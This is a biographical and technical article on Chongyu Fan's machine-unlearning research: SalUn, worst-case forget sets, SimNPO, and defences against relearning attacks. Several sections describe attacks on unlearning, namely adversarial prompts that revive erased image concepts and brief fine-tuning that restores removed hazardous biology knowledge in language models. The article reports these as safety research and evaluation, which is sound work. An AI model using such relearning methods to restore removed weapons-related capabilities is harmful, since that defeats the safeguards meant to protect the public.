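# Chongyu Fan: career and research on machine unlearning

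## Education, research group and current position

Chongyu Fan (樊翀宇) is a PhD student in computer science at Michigan State University, supervised by Sijia Liu in the Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning (OPTML) group. Most of Fan's papers are about machine unlearning, which means changing a trained AI model to remove the influence of chosen data, or a chosen ability, while preserving the rest of its performance. Since 2025 Fan has also written about reasoning models and about optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. Nearly all of this work is co-authored.

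### What machine unlearning is

A company that makes a photo app might train a model on its customers' albums so that the app can sort pictures by subject, such as dogs or beaches. One customer then closes their account and asks the company to erase everything, as European data protection law entitles people to do. The company can easily delete the files, but the model has already learned from them. What it learned is stored in its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. No single weight belongs to that customer, so the company has no obvious part of the model to delete.

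The customer's photos are the *forget set*, the data whose influence the company wants to remove. Everyone else's photos are the *retain set*, the data on which the model should perform as well as before. In *exact unlearning*, the company discards the model and trains a new one on the retain set alone. The new model cannot depend on the customer's photos because it was never trained on them, but retraining takes as much compute as the original training and must be repeated for the next customer's request. *Approximate unlearning* edits the existing model and aims to get close to the retrained one with a fraction of the compute.

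In this example, a successfully edited model should still label most of the customer's dogs as dogs, because a model retrained without the forgotten photos would have learned to recognize dogs from other people's albums. If the edited model gets all of them wrong, the edit has gone too far, and the unusual errors might even reveal which photos the company removed. Researchers therefore retrain a model where practical and judge methods that need less computation by how closely their results match it.

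With large language models that standard is mostly out of reach. Retraining one to check a single deletion would be absurdly expensive, and knowledge of how to build a weapon is not a folder of files that somebody can take out. Researchers instead pick text that stands for the unwanted knowledge as the forget set and ordinary text as the retain set. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Control*, a preprint with Fan as third author, write the task as minimizing

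$$\lambda f(\theta) + g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $f$ is an error score on the retain set, $g$ is the unlearning objective on the forget set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the first counts against the second.

The two terms often pull in different directions. Huang and colleagues measured how often by comparing their gradients. The gradient of a score is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises that score fastest, and the comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two:

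$$\tau = \frac{\nabla f \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert \, \lVert \nabla g \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means full agreement, and a negative value means that progress on one objective worsens the other. While removing hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B-Beta, a language model with about seven billion weights, they found negative values at certain training steps and in certain layers, mostly the higher ones, around layer 7. Forgetting therefore damages the rest of the model unevenly, and a method could target the steps and layers where the objectives conflict.

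### Why the authors want models to forget

Fan's supervisor, Liu, makes the general case for unlearning in *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, an undated set of slides. Liu compares unlearning to surgery on an AI model, meant for faults that shallow fixes cannot reach. The examples include leaks of personal information, copyright violations, and harmful outputs such as sexual images and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

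The papers Fan co-wrote give similar reasons. Huang and colleagues start from the safety and privacy requirements a model must meet before deployment. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because that reasoning can reveal what the model should have forgotten even when the final answer does not.

The reasons given for unlearning don't all require the same thing. For a deletion request, the model only has to stop depending on the customer's photos, and it doesn't matter if it could learn to recognize them again from fresh copies. For weapons knowledge, that would be a serious failure, because an attacker could restore the ability with a little extra training. Copyright seems to fall somewhere in between. A method can therefore meet the photo app's standard and still be of little use for safety.

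### From robotics to a PhD

Fan studied robotics at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan from September 2020 to June 2024 and was named an Outstanding Graduate. Fan's older CV also lists second prizes in three student modelling competitions and a utility-model patent for a lipreading method.

Fan began research on unlearning as an undergraduate. The entry *Chongyu Fan* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a first preprint in October 2023, early in Fan's final year. That paper, SalUn, presents a method for removing data and concepts from image models. Three more unlearning papers with Liu's group followed by May 2024, and all four later appeared at major conferences. Fan therefore arrived at Michigan State with a strong publication record for a new student.

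Neither Fan's CV nor Liu's explains how a robotics student in Wuhan came to work with a group in Michigan. Liu's CV marks Fan as a student author under Liu's supervision on SalUn, and on its GitHub page OPTML Group invites applications from interns, "externs" and visiting students. Fan may have joined through a similar arrangement.

Fan began the PhD in August 2024 according to the older CV, or in September according to Fan's home page. From May to August 2025, Fan was a research scientist intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The home page does not describe the project.

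In September 2026, Fan's GitHub profile listed Fan as a third-year PhD student under Liu. It is unclear whether Fan had another internship in the summer of 2026, since the news on the home page stops in June 2025. The most recent paper, *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (Fan, Gaowen Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from May 2026, gives no indication of one and lists Michigan State as Fan's only affiliation. Cisco and IBM appear on its title page only as co-authors' affiliations.

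Fan reviews papers for the main machine learning conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS). The only public records found for Fan are technical papers and their code, so any account of Fan's views on AI risk has to rely on the introductions to those papers, which Fan co-wrote.

### The OPTML group

Liu received a PhD in electrical and computer engineering from Syracuse University in 2016, spent a little over a year as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Michigan, and then worked at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab until the end of 2020. Liu joined Michigan State in January 2021, became an associate professor in July 2025, and remains affiliated with the MIT-IBM lab. Alfred Hero, one of Liu's two postdoctoral supervisors, co-authored two of Fan's papers.

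The group's stated long-term aim is to make AI systems "scalable and trustworthy", and Liu's CV divides the research the same way. Trustworthy AI covers attacks on models, privacy and unlearning, while scalable AI covers optimization, including zeroth-order methods, which train a model without computing gradients directly. In 2024 Liu received awards in both areas, a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation for zeroth-order learning and an Amazon award for a project on the role of unlearning in trustworthy generative AI. *Sijia Liu*, a profile by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, places Liu in the funder's programme on the science of trustworthy AI. Fan's one-line description of interests, "trustworthy and efficient" algorithms, is close to the group's aim, and Fan's papers cover both areas.

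Unlearning is a main focus of OPTML Group. Four of the five representative publications in trustworthy machine learning listed on Liu's CV concern it. They include SalUn and *To Generate or Not?*, which takes the attacker's perspective and shows that image generators are still easy to push into producing unsafe images after unlearning. All six repositories pinned on the group's GitHub page in August 2026 were also about unlearning, and Fan is an author of the papers behind four of them. Publishing both unlearning methods and attacks on them gives the group some protection against misjudging its own work, though less than independent testing would.

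Three of Liu's other students have each co-authored more than one paper with Fan. One of them, Jiancheng Liu, co-authored five, all first posted in 2023 or 2024. The two share first authorship on SalUn and on *Challenging Forgets*, which looks for the forget sets that are hardest to erase. They also share it with Licong Lin on *Simplicity Prevails*, which introduced SimNPO, an unlearning method for language models. The other two papers are *UnlearnCanvas*, a set of stylized images for testing unlearning in image generators, and *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training*, which tries to make erased concepts harder to bring back.

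Jinghan Jia and Jiancheng Liu had already led a paper on unlearning, *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), before Fan joined this line of work. Jia's home page also lists a 2024 paper on unlearning in language models with second-order optimization, which uses the curvature of the error score as well as its slope. In 2025 Jia and Fan shared first authorship on a paper that applies a related idea to relearning attacks, the short training runs that bring back what a model was made to forget. dblp lists eight papers they co-authored, including *EPiC*, which Jia led, on shortening the worked solutions from which reasoning models learn.

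Yihua Zhang, who received an IBM PhD fellowship in 2025, has seven papers with Fan on the same list. Zhang was first author of *UnlearnCanvas* and Fan was second. Zhang also co-authored SalUn and worked on CyclicReflex, Fan's method for steering how often a reasoning model stops to reconsider, and on *Downgrade to Upgrade*, which reports that simpler optimizers make unlearning more robust.

### Publications

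Fan had written or co-written at least fourteen papers by May 2026. Fan is first author on seven of them, sharing first authorship on at least four of those seven. The years below are conference years or, for preprints, posting years.

| Year | Paper | Venue | Fan's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *SalUn* | ICLR (spotlight) | First, shared with Jiancheng Liu |
| 2024 | *Challenging Forgets* | ECCV | First, shared with Jiancheng Liu |
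| 2024 | *UnlearnCanvas* | NeurIPS, datasets and benchmarks | Second of 11 |
| 2024 | *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training* | NeurIPS | Fifth of 9 |
| 2025 | *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* | ICML | First, shared with Jinghan Jia |
| 2025 | *Simplicity Prevails* (SimNPO) | NeurIPS | First, shared with Jiancheng Liu and Licong Lin |
| 2025 | *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* | NeurIPS (spotlight) | Fourth of 6 |
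| 2025 | *Reasoning Model Unlearning* | EMNLP | Second of 8 |
| 2025 | *EPiC* | Preprint | Third of 6 |
| 2025 | *Downgrade to Upgrade* | Preprint | Third of 6 |
| 2025 | *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* | Preprint | First of 5 |
| 2026 | *CyclicReflex* | ICLR | First of 5 |
| 2026 | *Subspace Control* | Preprint | Third of 10 |
| 2026 | *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* | Preprint | First of 5 |

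Public lists of Fan's papers differ in a few places. Fan's home page lists *Reasoning Model Unlearning* as a first-author paper, but Changsheng Wang comes first and Fan second in the conference proceedings, according to Fan's ACL Anthology page. dblp gives the same order. Shared first authorship would explain the difference, because bibliographies usually drop the asterisk that marks it, while Fan's home page includes shared papers in its count of first-author work.

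Co-author Yiwei Chen's CV lists Fan as fourth author on *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, a paper about identifying which parts of a prompt drive a language model's answer. The paper was missing from dblp in February 2026.

dblp may also err in the other direction. It credits Fan with a November 2025 preprint, *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, about models that receive one removal request after another. The subject fits. But none of the other five authors appears on any other paper in Fan's dblp entry, and Liu, who is on all the rest, is absent. It could be an outside collaboration or the work of another Chongyu Fan, and without a confirmed affiliation it should not count towards this one's record.

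## Removing data and concepts from image models

Fan's first unlearning paper, *SalUn*, presents a method for limiting the damage that forgetting does to the rest of a model. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that existing methods, when used to make an image generator forget airplanes, tended either to spoil its images of cars and horses as well or to leave it still drawing airplanes. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the data to be forgotten and freezes the rest.

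### How SalUn works

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, starts by scoring every weight. Before any unlearning, it computes the gradient of the model's error on the forget set and takes the absolute value of each entry. A large value means a small change to that weight would change the error a lot. The authors call this *weight saliency*, by analogy with the saliency maps that show which pixels most influenced a model's prediction.

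The scores determine a mask, which has a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each weight that stays fixed:

$$m = \mathbf{1}\left(\left|\nabla_\theta\, \ell_f(\theta; D_f)\big|_{\theta=\theta_o}\right| \ge \gamma\right).$$

Here $\theta_o$ stands for the original weights, $D_f$ for the forget set, $\ell_f$ for the error on that set, and $\gamma$ for the cutoff. The default cutoff is the median score, which lets half the weights change.

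Suppose a model has four weights, with gradients of 0.02, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.1. SalUn ignores the signs, so the scores are 0.02, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Their median is 0.2, so the mask is (0, 1, 1, 0). If the next training step would change the weights by 0.05, −0.04, 0.02 and 0.03, SalUn applies only the second and third changes. It computes the mask once, so the first and fourth weights keep their original values throughout.

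SalUn combines the mask with an older technique called random labelling, because the mask alone doesn't make the model forget anything. In a classifier, SalUn gives each forget-set image a random wrong label, such as "truck" for a dog, and trains the unfrozen weights on those labels. The conference version, *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also trains on the retain set with the correct labels.

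Diffusion models need a different version because they have no labels to scramble. They generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, so they learn to predict the noise in a noisy image, given a text prompt. SalUn pairs the unwanted concept with another one and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t \mid c') - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t \mid c)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{MSE}}(\theta; D_r),$$

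where $x_t$ is a noisy image of the unwanted concept, $c$ is its prompt, $c'$ is the substitute prompt and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's noise prediction. The first term shrinks as the model's prediction for "church" approaches its prediction for, say, "parachute". The second is the ordinary training error on the retain set $D_r$, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. To remove nudity, the authors paired "a photo of a nude person" with "a photo of a person wearing clothes" and generated 800 images for each prompt.

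### Results on classifiers

The main classifier test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Fan and colleagues picked 10% of the training photos at random as the forget set and compared each method's results with those of a model retrained without those photos.

They used four measures. *Forgetting accuracy* is the share of forget-set photos that the model labels wrongly. The *membership inference* score is the share of forget-set photos that a simulated attacker judges the model did not train on. The other two are accuracy on the retain set and on test photos. Since the retrained model is the standard, they average the differences from it across the four measures.

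| Method | Forgetting accuracy (%) | Membership inference (%) | Retain-set accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Average gap (points) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5.24 | 12.88 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 0 | 43.29 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.63 | 2.70 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 3.78 | 2.37 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 4.19 | 9.84 | 97.74 | 91.59 | 2.26 | 2.36 |
| Random labels, no mask | 7.61 | 37.36 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 7.15 | 2.64 |
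| SalUn | 2.85 | 14.39 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 1.15 | 2.66 |

SalUn came closest to retraining overall and took about a sixteenth of the time. ℓ1-sparse, a method from the earlier paper by Jia and Jiancheng Liu that pushes many weights towards zero during unlearning, came second. It was closer to retraining than SalUn on forgetting accuracy alone. When the authors removed half of the data, SalUn's average gap from retraining was 2.65 points, against 3.72 for the next best method. The reported times cover a single run and leave out the search over learning rates and mask sizes, which anyone using the method would also need to do.

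These figures are from the conference version. In the preprint, the gap for the 10% test is 0.78 in the main table and 1.13 in the appendix. For the 50% test, it is 1.97 and 1.92, respectively. SalUn comes first in every version, but a lead of a few tenths of a point over another method wouldn't mean much.

The average gap is a better summary than the "0.2% gap" to retraining mentioned in the preprint's abstract, which is far below any of these averages. The 0.2% figure most likely comes from forgetting accuracy alone with half the data removed, where the conference version lists 7.75% for SalUn and 7.91% for retraining. This is uncertain because the preprint's own tables show a larger difference there.

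SalUn's advantage over plain random labelling comes almost entirely from its membership inference score. Adding the mask cut the average gap by 6 points, and about 5.7 of those came from that measure. But the attack used to measure it is weak. The retrained model was not trained on any of the forget set, so a perfect attack would score 100% on it. This attack scored 12.88%, which means it misclassified about seven in eight unseen photos as training photos. SalUn's score is similar to the retrained model's under this attack, but a better attack might still tell the two models apart.

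The match is also less close on harder data. With 10% of the photos forgotten, SalUn's average gap was 7.54 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 6.10 on Tiny ImageNet. ℓ1-sparse had larger gaps, 12.68 and 15.46 points.

### Results on image generators

The authors had no retrained model to compare with because retraining Stable Diffusion, a popular text-to-image model, would have taken too much compute. They made the model forget one class at a time from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognized classes such as churches and golf balls. They then prompted it for the forgotten class and used a separate classifier to measure forgetting accuracy, the share of generated images in which the classifier doesn't find that class. They measured image quality on the other classes with FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real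 ones and is better when lower.

In the preprint, SalUn reached 99.40% forgetting accuracy, against 87.44% for Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an established method for removing concepts. SalUn's image quality was slightly worse, with an FID of 2.49 against 2.26. In the conference version, the forgetting scores are much closer, at 99.82% for SalUn and 99.40% for ESD, and SalUn has the better FID, 1.22 against 1.49. ESD's forgetting score for churches alone rose from 45.80% to 98.60%, presumably because of better settings.

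Forgetting accuracy has a further weakness in generators, because a ruined image also counts as a success. Fan and colleagues suspected that this explained ESD's perfect forgetting accuracy on a smaller generator trained on CIFAR-10, where its FID was 17.37, compared with 11.21 for SalUn. They were able to retrain this smaller model, which is the proper standard for comparison, and the retrained version's FID was 11.69, close to SalUn's.

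To test the removal of nudity, the authors used I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted exposed body parts in the images with an automatic detector. SalUn produced the fewest exposed body parts in every category, with ESD second. The original Stable Diffusion produced many.

However, these prompts were not designed to defeat unlearning. *To Generate or Not?*, the attack paper from Liu's group, showed that an attacker who searches for the right wording can often bring an erased concept back. During unlearning, AdvUnlearn, the method in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training*, repeatedly searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains the model to resist them. A penalty for damage to ordinary images keeps this training from ruining the generator. The method mainly modifies the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers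 for the image generator.

*UnlearnCanvas* tests for side effects using images that show the same kinds of objects in many painting styles. Researchers can remove one style from a model and check whether it still draws the objects and the other styles correctly, or remove an object and check the styles. The Imagenette test can't separate effects on styles from effects on objects because it only has objects.

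### Whether the choice of weights matters

SalUn relies on its mask to find the right weights. In the classifier tests, Fan and colleagues compared the mask only with no mask, so the results don't show whether these particular weights matter or whether freezing any half of the model would have helped as much.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for the removal of whole classes in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They started from the same trained ResNet-18 and applied random labelling with SalUn's mask, with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, keeping everything else the same. They did this for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with three random seeds.

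All three versions stopped predicting the forgotten class. To test whether information about the class remained, Habbati and colleagues averaged the model's internal features for five images of that class. They then checked how often other images of the class were closer to that average than to other classes' averages.

| Model | Forgotten class recovered, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2 |
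| Random mask | 93.9 |
| No mask | 93.6 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 |

The choice of mask made no meaningful difference, and none of the three came close to retraining. On CIFAR-100 this test was uninformative, because even the retrained model scored about the same as the others. The masks were also equivalent on both datasets in a second test, which trains a simple classifier on the internal features. This second test is a crude measure of forgetting, though, because the classifier recovered 91.8% of the forgotten class even from the retrained CIFAR-10 model.

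Habbati and colleagues traced the result to the gradients. Before any masking, about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 lies in the last two of the network's four main blocks and its output layer. Most of the unlearning therefore happens in those layers under any mask that keeps half of the weights. SalUn's masks also depend very little on the class to forget. On an overlap scale where identical masks score 1 and random ones about 0.33, masks for two different classes scored 0.397, while a class's mask and one computed from the retain set scored 0.395.

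The late layers aren't essential for forgetting, though. When the researchers froze the last block and the output layer and trained only the earlier layers, accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0 and 4%. All these versions share the same objective, which only trains the model to change its answers. That seems a better explanation for why information about the class remains inside the model.

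Habbati and colleagues' experiment didn't include diffusion models or the removal of randomly chosen photos, where SalUn's mask greatly improved the membership score. The SalUn paper does compare its mask with random masks on diffusion models. When Fan and colleagues used a random mask to remove airplanes from the CIFAR-10 generator, the generator produced noise for airplanes and worse images of several other classes. SalUn's mask avoided both problems. This favours SalUn's mask, but the evidence is a set of sample images from one small model with one forgotten class.

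The case for using weight saliency to remove classes from classifiers now looks weak, though the question is still open for generators. Fan, Liu and colleagues' conference slides for *SalUn* listed finer masks among the remaining limitations. If a random mask works equally well, finer masks are unlikely to help remove classes.

SalUn's scores date from 2023 and 2024, so they shouldn't be taken as a current ranking. Habbati and colleagues still describe saliency masking as widely used, but they study how it works and don't compare SalUn with newer methods. They see more promise in methods that change a model's internal features directly.

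### The hardest photos to forget

The main classifier tests also relied on random forget sets, while a real customer's photos are not a random sample. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, looked for the forget set on which unlearning has the least visible effect. They gave each training photo $z_i$ a number $w_i$, which is 1 if the photo belongs to the forget set and 0 if not. The search then has two levels. The inner level unlearns the current forget set:

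$$\theta_u(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \left[(1-w_i)\,\ell(\theta; z_i) - w_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i)\right].$$

This lowers the error $\ell$ on the photos to keep and raises it on the photos to forget. The outer level then chooses a new forget set of $m$ photos:

$$\min_w \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w); z_i) + \gamma \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad \sum_i w_i = m.$$

It searches for the photos on which the model still does best after unlearning is applied to them. The term with $\gamma$ makes the search more stable.

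Changing the forget set also changes the unlearned model, so an exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every choice through the whole inner training run. The authors avoid this by using only the sign of each gradient entry in that run. A tiny change in $w$ almost never flips a sign, so its effect on the unlearned model is zero almost everywhere and can be left out of the calculation. The gradient for each photo is then the model's error on that photo after unlearning plus $2\gamma w_i$. Photos the model still gets right move into the forget set, while those it gets wrong move out. The authors allow fractional values of $w_i$ along the way, repeat the two levels about 20 times and keep the $m$ photos with the highest values.

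They then retrained a model on CIFAR-10 without the selected photos, using a forget set of 10%. A retrained model mislabelled 5.28% of a random forget set but none of the worst-case set. The membership score was 12.86% for the random set and zero for the worst-case set, meaning the attacker mistook all the unseen worst-case photos for training photos. Test accuracy rose slightly, from 94.38% to 94.66%.

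The selected photos seem to be typical ones that add little to the rest. A large share of those from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits used in the study to predict hair colour, showed blond women, who are common in that dataset. On CIFAR-100, a model trained without the selected 5% or 10% of photos did better on test photos than one trained on all of them.

"Hardest to forget" is therefore a slightly misleading description, because the retrained model behaves as if it had seen these photos, although it never did. A method that did nothing would score almost perfectly on them, so the worst-case test can't detect methods that forget too little, though it is good at detecting those that forget too much. One of the nine methods tested, CF-k, comes close to doing nothing, since it only trains the last few layers further on the retain set. It forgot almost nothing on random forget sets, where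 its forgetting accuracy was 0.02%, against 5.28% for retraining. Yet on the worst-case set it had the smallest average gap of all, 0.08 points.

On the worst-case set, SalUn made the model forget too much, and its average gap grew to 24.51 points, from 1.89 on random sets. The model still labelled about 99% of the forgotten photos correctly, but the attacker judged 96.43% of them to be new to the model, compared with none for the retrained model. In the photo app, this difference could reveal which photos the company had removed. The other three methods that rely on wrong labels did even worse, with gaps between 24.88 and 37.22 points. Fan and colleagues concluded that such methods give a "false" sense of effectiveness, although three of the four authors had also written SalUn.

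Random forget sets can also make a method look better or worse by chance. SCRUB, another of the nine methods, had an average forgetting accuracy of 12.42% over ten trials on random sets, with a standard deviation of 19.82 points, compared with 0.01 on worst-case sets. A comparison based on a single random set could rank the methods almost arbitrarily. A sound evaluation needs several random sets to identify methods that forget too little and a worst-case set to identify those that forget too much.

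## Removing knowledge from language models

SalUn makes a classifier forget by training it on wrong labels. Language models write free text, so most unlearning methods for them lower the probability of the answers in the forget set instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse. It doesn't limit how much the model changes, and it often ruins the model. Fan has worked on how strongly to lower each answer's probability and how to stop an attacker from undoing the unlearning.

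### From NPO to SimNPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler form of gradient ascent. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, the *reference model*, and minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the current model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

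$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}.$$

The weight is 1 when the two models give the answer the same probability, and it falls towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than it was originally. $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls. NPO therefore makes smaller updates on answers it has already suppressed.

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found two faults in this scheme, which three of the paper's seven authors had helped to develop in the NPO paper. One is that unlearning starts from the reference model, so every weight starts at 1. This makes NPO begin as plain gradient ascent, and it can do much of its damage in the first few passes through the data.

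The other fault is that NPO measures only how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting point and ignores how well the model had learned the answer. Fan and colleagues trained a model on half of a forget set and then unlearned both halves. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with retraining, NPO scored 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had memorized. Their own method, SimNPO, scored 0.70 on both.

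SimNPO drops the reference model and divides by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)\right].$$

The weight becomes

$$w' = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1 + \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}.$$

Suppose a model has memorized two answers, one of 5 tokens and one of 50, and gives every token in them a probability of 0.9. Later in unlearning, that probability has fallen to 0.8. With $\beta$ at 0.1 for NPO and 2.5 for SimNPO, both within the ranges the authors searched, the weights are:

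| Method and stage | 5-token answer | 50-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NPO, later | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| SimNPO, start | 0.174 | 0.0174 |
| SimNPO, later | 0.146 | 0.0146 |

Each weight applies to every token in the answer. At the start, NPO's weights add up to 5 for the short answer and 50 for the long one, while SimNPO's add up to 0.87 for both. NPO therefore gives most of its weight to long answers. In the paper's tests, NPO came closer to retraining on the longer half of a forget set (0.81) than on the shorter half (0.58).

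### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Fan and colleagues used three public benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about invented authors, whom a model can only know from the benchmark's training data. MUSE tests whether a model can forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. From WMDP, they used multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison.

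TOFU's main score, *forget quality*, is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the unlearned model and a retrained one. A value near 0 means the test detects a difference. MUSE scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | Original | Retrained | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% forgotten: forget quality | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU, 5% forgotten: utility | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
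| MUSE News: knowledge of forgotten articles | 62.93 | 33.32 | 56.93 | 44.84 |
| MUSE News: knowledge to keep | 54.31 | 53.79 | 37.58 | 39.65 |
| MUSE Books: knowledge to keep | 67.01 | 74.50 | 23.71 | 48.27 |
| WMDP: accuracy on hazardous questions (%) | 65 | – | 26 | 26 |
| WMDP: general knowledge (MMLU, %) | 59 | – | 44 | 48 |

SimNPO matches or beats NPO in every row, but some of the differences are not meaningful. NPO's forget quality of 0.79 and SimNPO's 0.99 are both far above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so neither method's result is statistically distinguishable from retraining. With 10% of the authors forgotten, the values were 0.29 for NPO and 0.45 for SimNPO.

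TOFU's utility score can also hide damage. In the 10% test, SimNPO's utility was 0.62, the same as the original model's. But for authors it was supposed to retain, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones had fallen from 0.98 to 0.54. Better scores on real authors and world facts offset this drop.

SimNPO left accuracy on WMDP at 26%, about what guessing among four options would give, but it lowered general knowledge by 11 points. RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal features for hazardous text, left accuracy at 32% and lowered general knowledge by only 2 points. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SimNPO has not solved this trade-off.

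In an outside comparison of nine methods on a shared platform, *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) named SimNPO and RMU as strong performers but warned that the rankings were sensitive.

### Relearning attacks and the sharpness-aware defence

Relearning attacks require access to a model's weights, so they matter most for models that anyone can download. The attacker usually trains the model on a few examples from the forget set. If the model also regains knowledge that those examples don't contain, unlearning had only suppressed that knowledge.

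Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, showed that a little training can restore unlearned knowledge. NPO had cut Zephyr-7B-Beta's accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 65% to 26%. Training for one pass over 20 forget-set examples brought it back to 43%, and one pass over 60 brought it to 63%.

Their defence trains the model so that forgetting survives the worst small change to its weights:

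$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

The attacker makes the change $\delta$, and $\rho$ limits its size. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten, so the attacker tries to raise it. The term $\ell_r$ is the ordinary error on the retain set. This approach applies *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), an existing technique for helping models generalize, to the forget loss.

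Finding the worst change exactly would be too expensive, so SAM approximates it with two gradient steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss at the current weights and move a distance $\rho$ in that direction, so that $\delta = \rho\,\nabla\ell_f(\theta)/\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$. With a gradient of (3, 4) and $\rho = 0.01$, the move is (0.006, 0.008).
2. Compute the gradient of the forget loss at the shifted weights. Then return to the original weights and update them with that gradient, together with the gradient of the retain loss.

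For small $\rho$, this is roughly the same as minimizing $\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$. The second term penalizes steepness, so training favours weights where the forget loss is flat and small changes to the weights barely affect it.

The paper also tests four other ways to smooth the loss. Randomized smoothing averages the loss over random changes to the weights, and a gradient penalty adds the steepness term directly. Curvature regularization penalizes how quickly the gradient changes, while weight averaging combines versions of the model saved during training. The table shows accuracy before any attack, both on the hazardous questions, where lower is better, and on general knowledge.

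| Method | No attack (%) | 20 examples (%) | 40 examples (%) | 60 examples (%) | 20 examples, three passes (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| + SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 | 42 |
| + randomized smoothing | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 | 41 |
| + curvature regularization | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 48 | 43 |
| + gradient penalty | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 57 | 45 |
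| + weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 | 46 |

SAM gave the best protection, tying with randomized smoothing at 40 examples, but it only slowed the attack. After 60 examples, the model had regained about three quarters of the accuracy it had lost, compared with nearly all of it under plain NPO. With $\rho$ at a tenth of the paper's value of 0.01, SAM added little protection, and at ten times that value, unlearning removed less knowledge in the first place.

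SAM also helped when combined with RMU and when the attacker trained the model on unrelated news, maths or film reviews. It also protected against adversarial prompts, which don't change the model's weights. These prompts undid much of NPO's effect, but none of it when NPO was combined with SAM.

### Later tests of the defence

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger attack in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They used unlearning to try to remove a set of facts from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on 80% of them for up to 100 passes, and tested it on the other 20%. Any accuracy above chance therefore had to come from knowledge still in the model.

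NPO with SAM lost most of its unlearning effect. Accuracy on biology questions returned to 61.9%, compared with 66.7% for plain NPO and 64.0% for the original model. On cybersecurity questions, both versions returned to about the original model's 57.6%.

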